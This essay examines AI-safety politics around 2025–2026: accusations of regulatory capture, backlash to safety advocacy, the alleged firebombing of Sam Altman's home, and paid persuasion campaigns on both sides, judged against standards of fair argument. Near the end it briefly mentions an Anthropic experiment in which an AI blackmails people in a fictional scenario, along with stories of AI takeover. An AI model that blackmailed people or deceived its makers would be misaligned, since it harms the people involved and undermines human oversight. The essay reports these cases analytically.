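Andreessen had already questioned his opponents' motives in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published that June. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, while bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who would profit from rules that keep out startups as the bootleggers.

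David Sacks, the White House's AI czar at the time, made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay admitting that he was afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to regulate in the company's interest.

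The charge has some basis. A large company can afford lawyers and safety reports that would strain a startup, and Anthropic had just supported SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI. But as Dario Amodei pointed out in his reply, the law's heaviest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they burden Anthropic but not its smallest competitors. Even if Anthropic benefited from a rule, that wouldn't show that Clark was pretending to be afraid.

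By then the opposition also had money. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Brockman had helped found OpenAI out of fear that the wrong person would control AGI, so a developer can take the danger seriously and still fund efforts to defeat people who want to regulate AI.

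### Did safety advocates bring this on themselves?

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who objected to Kulveit's essay, thinks safety advocates did much to create the resistance they met. They had sought money, government jobs and rules that would put AI under the control of a few trusted institutions, and people tend to push back when they see a group gathering power, even if its intentions are good.

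Ngo's main example, in 2024, was open source. Anyone can download and run an open-source AI model, and some safety advocates wanted to restrict such models because nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release. Ngo thought this hostility to open source was perhaps the biggest reason e/acc (effective accelerationism) grew from scattered anonymous accounts into an organized political force. Accelerationists adapted a libertarian flag with the words "come and take it", where "it" meant the chips that run AI. Ngo also knew principled libertarians, too mature to be drawn in by internet jokes, who had moved towards the accelerationists because both groups opposed SB 1047, the earlier California safety bill.

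One reply is that people who passionately want AGI soon would have fought regulation anyway. Someone would eventually have proposed a specific law, and any specific law gives its opponents something to organize against. If so, safety advocates could have avoided a fight only by never asking for regulation.

Ngo answered that disagreement doesn't automatically become organized opposition. Silicon Valley quarreled with Democrats for most of a decade before organizing against them. Many people there favored innovation and disliked regulation, but they might have put their energy into another cause if AI safety hadn't been a convenient enemy.

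He therefore recommends that advocates leave gaps in their proposals. A plan might do nothing about 20% of the scenarios that worry its author, because covering them would provoke far more resistance than it was worth. For example, he thinks someone who mainly fears the big labs should ignore open source and accept a small chance that a group of hackers builds AGI first. One critic objected that open source included more than hackers. Meta was then the largest supplier of open models, and its best one rivaled the leading closed models, so ignoring open source might have left a large gap.

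California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after a fierce campaign against it. A year later, after a much quieter fight, he signed SB 53, a less demanding bill that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This is rough evidence for Ngo's advice. But Sacks attacked Anthropic about two weeks after the signing, so even a modest law didn't satisfy the White House.

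The July 2026 letter also supports Ngo, since its modest request won over even an OpenAI employee with many accelerationist followers.

Ngo admitted that he had no evidence to show others, only impressions from knowing both communities well. Investors with large stakes in AI had a reason to fight costly rules no matter who proposed them, so some organized opposition was probably unavoidable. Safety advocates more plausibly influenced when it formed, what slogans it used and how many enthusiasts joined without pay.

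### Threats or advertisements?

Other people don't believe the warnings. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that this is partly because the companies spent about five years talking to researchers they wanted to hire and investors they needed money from. An executive who tells a worried researcher that AI might kill everyone shows her that he takes her concern seriously. But such remarks were on video and Twitter, and people outside the industry eventually heard them. Some were horrified that anyone would build such a thing, and others assumed the executives were boasting about their products. When executives later tried to sound reassuring, the old recordings made it look as if they had changed their story.

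Journalists often suspect that claims about AI's abilities are boasts. When Sun writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She attributes this partly to cryptocurrency, whose promoters said it would replace the global financial system and left reporters feeling misled. The public has become sceptical of the companies' promises too, and Sun constantly hears people ask where the cancer cure is.

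A forecast of mass unemployment is especially easy to read either as a warning to workers or as a sign to investors that AI can replace paid staff. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, notes that such statements may help justify the companies' valuations but have also partly caused the backlash against AI. He cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one.

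In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic openly disagreed about AI's effect on jobs, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports. Chris Olah of Anthropic warned in his speech at the Vatican of "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". The same week, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the head of an Australian bank that he was "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then.

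Each could find support in the news. Meta had just laid off nearly 8,000 people, and companies including Coinbase and Shopify had linked their restructuring to AI. But Microsoft's former chief AI officer, Sophia Velastegui, told Axios that the technology was becoming a convenient explanation for any layoff, and that companies also cut staff to pay for AI. Stanford researchers found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen 4.3%.

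Olah and Altman contradicted each other less than the headlines suggested. Olah was talking about what could happen, and Altman mostly about what had happened so far. AI could have eliminated few jobs by May 2026 and still eliminate many by 2030. They did disagree about how likely this was, since Altman also thought a jobs apocalypse improbable. Each position also suited the speaker's company, so readers could reasonably discount both men's claims. OpenAI has a huge number of ordinary users, who don't want to hear that AI will take their jobs, while Anthropic's reputation depends partly on being candid about risks.

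Warnings about AI aren't only marketing, because people with nothing to sell make them too. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could warn people freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky was worried about superintelligence long before anyone had a chatbot to sell, and he wants governments to ban superintelligence. Jacob Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The researchers Sun interviewed were also gloomier off the record, which is the opposite of what we should expect from marketing.

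These examples show that many people are sincere, but a sincere warning can still be wrong, and a company can still find it useful. Sun suggests a better test, which is to ask independent experts the same question. She finds that people inside and outside the companies are seriously worried about AI helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so she doubts that those warnings are hype. But independent experts disagree widely about extinction, as the surveys and the forecasting tournament showed.

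The suspicion that warnings are marketing is most reasonable when the warnings are about jobs, because developers expect much more disruption than most economists do. But these warnings could also be sincere. An engineer who has only worked in software could overestimate how easily AI will automate other jobs, and her employer could then repeat her mistake to investors.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

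Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set an outside gate on fire, but nobody was hurt. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that the man traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw the firebomb, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the complaint, officers found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning". In it, he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman, called for the killing of other AI executives and their investors, and listed names and addresses.

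A court has to decide whether these allegations are true. Moreno-Gama faces the federal charges as well as state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, told a court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, Courthouse News reports. In July she said he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. A judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

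The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) describes six long posts he published on his Substack between January and March. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he blames "a few insecure men at the top" for the decision to build AI and praises a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. On Discord, he called himself Butlerian Jihadist, after humanity's war on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. KRDO reports that he also talked with the hosts of a podcast about AI about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

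He had been in contact with two protest groups. PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI by legal means, while Stop AI also uses civil disobedience. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "close to midnight" and time to act, and a moderator threatened to ban him if he called for violence. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after hearing that it would.

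Both groups had an obvious reason to distance themselves from him, but investigators can check their statements against the messages. After the attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting his posts as part of a routine ban, but stopped after realizing the posts might be evidence.

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Kirchner had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in the dispute that followed. Stop AI said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it had warned the major companies' security staff about him. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

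### Did the warnings cause it?

Altman first suspected that an article had contributed to the attack. In a blog post that day, he wrote that "words have power too" and mentioned an "incendiary" profile of him published a few days earlier, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He later withdrew the word "incendiary". Moreno-Gama was writing about his fear of extinction months before the profile appeared, so it can't have caused that fear, though it might have affected when he acted or whom he targeted.

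Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* quotes Altman's appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". A week after the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He criticized both the "doomers" and those who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed only one side, writing that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. People on X replied that AI executives had often warned of disaster themselves. Altman had been doing so since 2015, so someone could have learned to fear AI from him rather than from protesters.

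Researchers who study such movements disagree too. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of PauseAI, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book about anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment and, among a few people, violence.

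Moreno-Gama had evidently encountered warnings about extinction, and his posts suggest that he believed them. Prosecutors say that he acted on them. But nobody knows what he would have done without them. If he was psychotic, he might have fixed on another danger and another target. Or the illness might have made him violent, while the warnings led him to target Altman.

One attack is weak evidence about whether talk of extinction makes violence more common. Suppose AI executives would suffer an average of one attack a decade if nobody talked about extinction, and two if people did. If attacks happen independently, the chance of at least one in a decade is 63% without the talk and 86% with it, so an attack is only slight evidence that the talk increases violence. Axios saw no clear trend in AI-related violence that April, although someone appeared to have fired a gun towards Altman's property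 days after the firebombing.

Hostility to AI may also turn violent without any talk of extinction. Earlier that month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in the previous year in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policies or data centers.

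Safety advocates responded by condemning violence and discussing how to prevent it. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, said that preventing radicalization needed constant effort because people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts, though he didn't blame the safety community. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought nonviolent protest was now more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". No one has tested her claim, but if she is right, campaigners who stop protesting to calm things down could leave frightened people with fewer peaceful options.

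There is little sign that the attack changed what developers think about AI. Altman wrote afterwards that people's fear of AI was valid, and mostly repeated views he had expressed before. In July hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the letter about slowing AI down, so the attack hadn't made the subject taboo. The attack may have affected how executives talk. Altman's cheerful remarks about jobs came the following month, but OpenAI's preparations to sell shares and the employment figures could also explain them. A developer who felt threatened might also avoid being seen with protesters who share her worries, even if she is as worried as before.

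## Who tries to influence developers on purpose, and which methods are fair?

The most direct way to influence AI researchers is to talk to them one at a time. Vael Gates founded the nonprofit Arkose to do this, after asking machine-learning researchers which introductions to AI risk they liked. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals, and 78% of them said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That figure probably overstates the calls' effect, since people who agree to a call are presumably already curious, and they were reporting to the organization that had just helped them. Arkose approached professors and doctoral students as well as people in industry, so only some of the 311 could have worked at frontier companies.

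Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000, far less than labs pay to recruit such people, but it closed because it couldn't raise enough money. Gates later announced Humans in Control, which organizes ordinary Americans across party lines to support AI safeguards.

Much of the safety movement has turned to the public in the same way. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. That money helped people get jobs in AI labs, universities and government. Safety groups now also pay for videos, which can reach developers only by chance or through the voters, politicians and relatives who watch them.

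### What companies tell the people they want to hire

AI companies also approach developers directly, and they have more to offer. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* describes a four-month program that pays participants in the United States $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, a total of roughly $125,000 a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a similar program for outside researchers. It pays them for nearly five months and offers them desks at a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, but doesn't give them access to OpenAI's internal systems.

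These fellowships pay for safety research, and more than 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced a paper or other public work. The fellowships also put talented outsiders in regular contact with a company's staff. Someone who came to study the dangers of AI may leave believing that the company is the best place to study them. Nobody seems to have tested this by surveying fellows before and after the program.

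A reputation for safety helps with hiring as well. After several resignations at OpenAI in May 2024, Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of Sam Altman might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. The companies' best argument to recruits who worry about AI is the familiar one that a careful company should reach superintelligence first, which Fortune (2026) also reports. With this argument, companies can present the job as a way to reduce the danger. But applicants can't check what each company would do with a superintelligence, and any company can claim to be the careful one.

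Executives' essays and posts are harder to classify because they have several audiences. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that two days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. He may have been writing for governments and rival labs, but his own researchers could read it too. A post like that can keep a worried employee in her job by showing that her managers share her fears, and she can quote it to them if they race anyway.

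### Paying creators to warn people

In early 2026, 11 online creators spent eight weeks in San Francisco on the Frame Fellowship, which trained them to explain AI safety. In *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, its co-founder Singh (2026) writes that he turned down a six-figure consulting job and moved to the Bay Area after *AI 2027* made a strong impression on him. Manifund, Mox and Explainable presented the program, according to Sixsmith's *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship*. The advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, promised flights, housing, meals and a stipend. But Sixsmith, who had won a place, asked donors for up to $12,500 for travel and living costs, which gives a rough idea of the cost per person.

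The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the fellowship required 60% of what the creators published during the eight weeks to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work or about extinction could both meet this requirement. Singh counts more than 260 pieces of content and estimates over 7 million views.

Other safety groups hire creators who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

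Videos about AI safety are aimed at the public. Mox once pitched a creator fellowship by saying that such videos buy "two hours of attention per dollar". At that rate, the $1,000 that Arkose spent on one call would buy 120,000 minutes of viewing. But suppose 5,000 of 250 million American adults are developers, and they watch no more of these videos than anyone else. They would then account for about 2.4 of those minutes. Even if they watched ten times as much as other people, $1,000 would buy only about 24 minutes of their time.

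Creators can reach developers in other ways, such as protests. Michael Trazzi, a Frame fellow, organized one with more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose employees almost certainly saw it.

In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, the rationalist community's conference center in Berkeley. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute paid part of the cost. The creators lived there free as long as they posted a short video every day, on any subject they liked. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organizers, said that anyone running such a program has to try hard not to create an "indoctrination camp" by accident. The organizers let the creators choose their subjects partly because they hoped some would become famous and could be asked for help later.

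### Paying people to promote AI

The industry's side has more money for politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and some to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The industry wasn't all on one side, since the total includes money from Anthropic, which has backed a group that wants stricter rules.

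Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, the super PAC that Greg Brockman helped launch. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its purpose as advertising for federal rather than state regulation. By the end of August 2026, it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, or about a dollar per supporter.

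Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share mostly pro-industry articles over more than a year. They shared the articles through tracking links associated with Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", some defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and others called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI.

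Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a critic of the industry. Urban Legend declined to comment. Radauskas (2026) notes in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* that there is no conclusive link to Nvidia. Urban Legend also works for clients with opposing aims, so the posts may not all have come from one sponsor.

These campaigns seem to target mainly voters and the Trump administration. An influencer who calls OpenAI woke is unlikely to change the mind of an engineer who works there. Memes on X are more likely to reach her. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link the super PAC to several anonymous accounts that mocked its opponents. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It often quarreled with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic who had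 started posting about AI on the same day, which suggests that the same people may have been writing the posts for both accounts.

### Truth or persuasiveness?

People who dislike such methods often borrow a distinction from Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. A symmetric weapon works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Health officials can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. An asymmetric weapon works better for people who are right. Without such weapons, Alexander wrote, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence". His main example is patient debate between two people who want to talk, respect each other, stick to the subject and have no audience to impress.

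By this standard, Arkose's private calls were among the fairest methods used on AI researchers, and among the hardest to fund. But Alexander didn't want people to give up symmetric weapons, since their opponents would go on using them. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), he also worried that reasoned debate may sometimes favor the wrong side. That could happen at an AI company if the best evidence of danger is confidential, since an employee who has seen it may lose a public argument to someone who hasn't.

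Commenters on Gates and Burns's study of introductions to AI risk disagreed about how to persuade AI researchers. One suggested starting with ideas that fit what researchers already believe and letting them work out the implications over several months. Another found this frightening. He thought people who accepted the danger because of arguments that didn't track the truth would be unlikely to do useful safety research, and that recruiting this way would fill the movement with such people.

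Some methods of persuasion may attract mostly credulous followers. Suppose a company has 800 careful engineers and 200 credulous ones. A sound technical argument persuades 30% of each group, making 300 converts, 20% of them credulous. A thrilling video persuades 5% of the careful engineers and 60% of the credulous ones, making 160 converts, 75% of them credulous. The video might still be useful for collecting signatures, since a credulous person's name counts as much as anyone else's, but it would be a bad way to find people to check whether an AI is deceiving its makers.

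The first commenter replied that he had never proposed saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for people who doubt the danger to use the same approach on him. He also thought it more honest to suggest things for someone to think about than to push them towards a conclusion, because they could still decide he was wrong. Others agreed that it was fine to adapt a message's tone, timing and length to the audience, as long as nothing in it was misleading. The second commenter said this explanation made him much more comfortable.

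A third person argued that if AI might soon kill everyone, safety advocates should use whatever arguments convince people most, whether or not they are true. But anyone who believes in an emergency could use the same reasoning, including someone who thinks China is about to win the AI race. Developers are also well placed to discover that an argument was false, and they would then have good reason to distrust the next one.

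The rule that one may tailor a message but not mislead leaves some difficult cases. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Both may be accurate, but Utah voters who see the Texas ad will realize that the sponsors don't care about MAGA either way. A sponsor could test tailored messages by asking whether each audience would still trust its message after seeing the other audience's. Explaining AI risk to engineers with equations and to their parents with stories should pass this test.

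When opponents popularize an insult like "doomer", safety advocates may want one of their own. In an online discussion of which memes about AGI to spread, one participant objected that it would be better to end this kind of warfare than to join it, though he admitted that this was ambitious and that people might have to do some of both. A counter-slogan gives the other side a reason to write another, and each round leaves less room for argument. The exchange also favors whichever side can pay to repeat its slogans more often. Build American AI's $50 million is more than 40 times what the Future of Life Institute plans to spend on creators each year. A side with less money and better arguments should want developers to decide by reading the arguments. But if it never answers a label like "doomer", some developers may dismiss those arguments unread.

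### Three hard cases

Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, has started telling stories about how a superhuman AI might take over the world. Someone who insists on choosing arguments for their truth will object that a good storyteller could make almost any disaster seem likely. Someone who allows tailoring can accept even an improbable story if viewers learn how likely it is. For example, the storyteller might give a particular plot a 1% chance and some kind of AI catastrophe a 15% chance. It would be misleading to let viewers apply the 15% to the plot, or to dismiss the whole danger because one detailed version of it is unlikely. The storyteller could prevent both mistakes by briefly stating both estimates.

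Titles are harder to qualify. Spartz made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it got 10 million views. He had found a basis for the word in Anthropic's paper, so he could say the title wasn't false. But the scenario was fictional, and many people who saw only the title probably imagined a real attempt to kill someone. The title breaks even the more permissive rule if "nothing misleading" covers what viewers will predictably infer. Developers may also trust him less because of it, since they are the people most likely to know the paper.

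An undisclosed payment should count as unfair under both views, even if every word the creator says is true. Viewers think the opinion is independent, and they would trust it less if they knew about the money. When 80 influencers take money from one firm, viewers may also think that 80 people reached the same conclusion separately. For an idea that people adopt only after hearing it from several others, a hidden sponsor is faking the most important evidence, which is independent agreement.

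Safety groups don't always meet this standard without prompting either. The Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that trains journalists, paid the salary of an NBC News reporter who wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, partly funds Tarbell. Talking Biz News reports that NBC disclosed the connection only after OpenAI pointed it out. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell says neither it nor its donors control what its fellows write. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which investigated Build American AI's supporters.

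The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* requires the creators it funds to disclose its support. This differs from most of the Urban Legend posts, but a "sponsored" label doesn't reveal everything a viewer might want to know. For example, it wouldn't reveal that Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode for ControlAI, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Frame's 60% rule set the subject of the videos and left the conclusions to the creators. But, coincidentally, 60% of its fellows later received money or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. A creator who hoped for that money had a reason to reach conclusions those groups would favor, and a disclosure that mentioned only the fellowship wouldn't reveal that incentive.

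The remaining case is a celebrity who repeats a true argument without understanding it. By Alexander's definition this is a symmetric weapon, since the celebrity's fans would have listened just as eagerly to a false argument. The tailoring view permits it unless the celebrity pretends to be an expert. Tyler Alterman, who took part in the camp at Lighthaven, raised a practical objection. He told Transformer that if the singer Ariana Grande suddenly started talking about AI safety, many of her fans would find it jarring.

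Another reason the method would probably fail with developers is that they defer on technical questions to people they respect, and a singer who can't answer the first objection will make the argument look weaker than it is. She could still do some good by saying she isn't an expert and introducing someone who is. Senator Bernie Sanders did something similar when he made a video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and could answer detailed questions.
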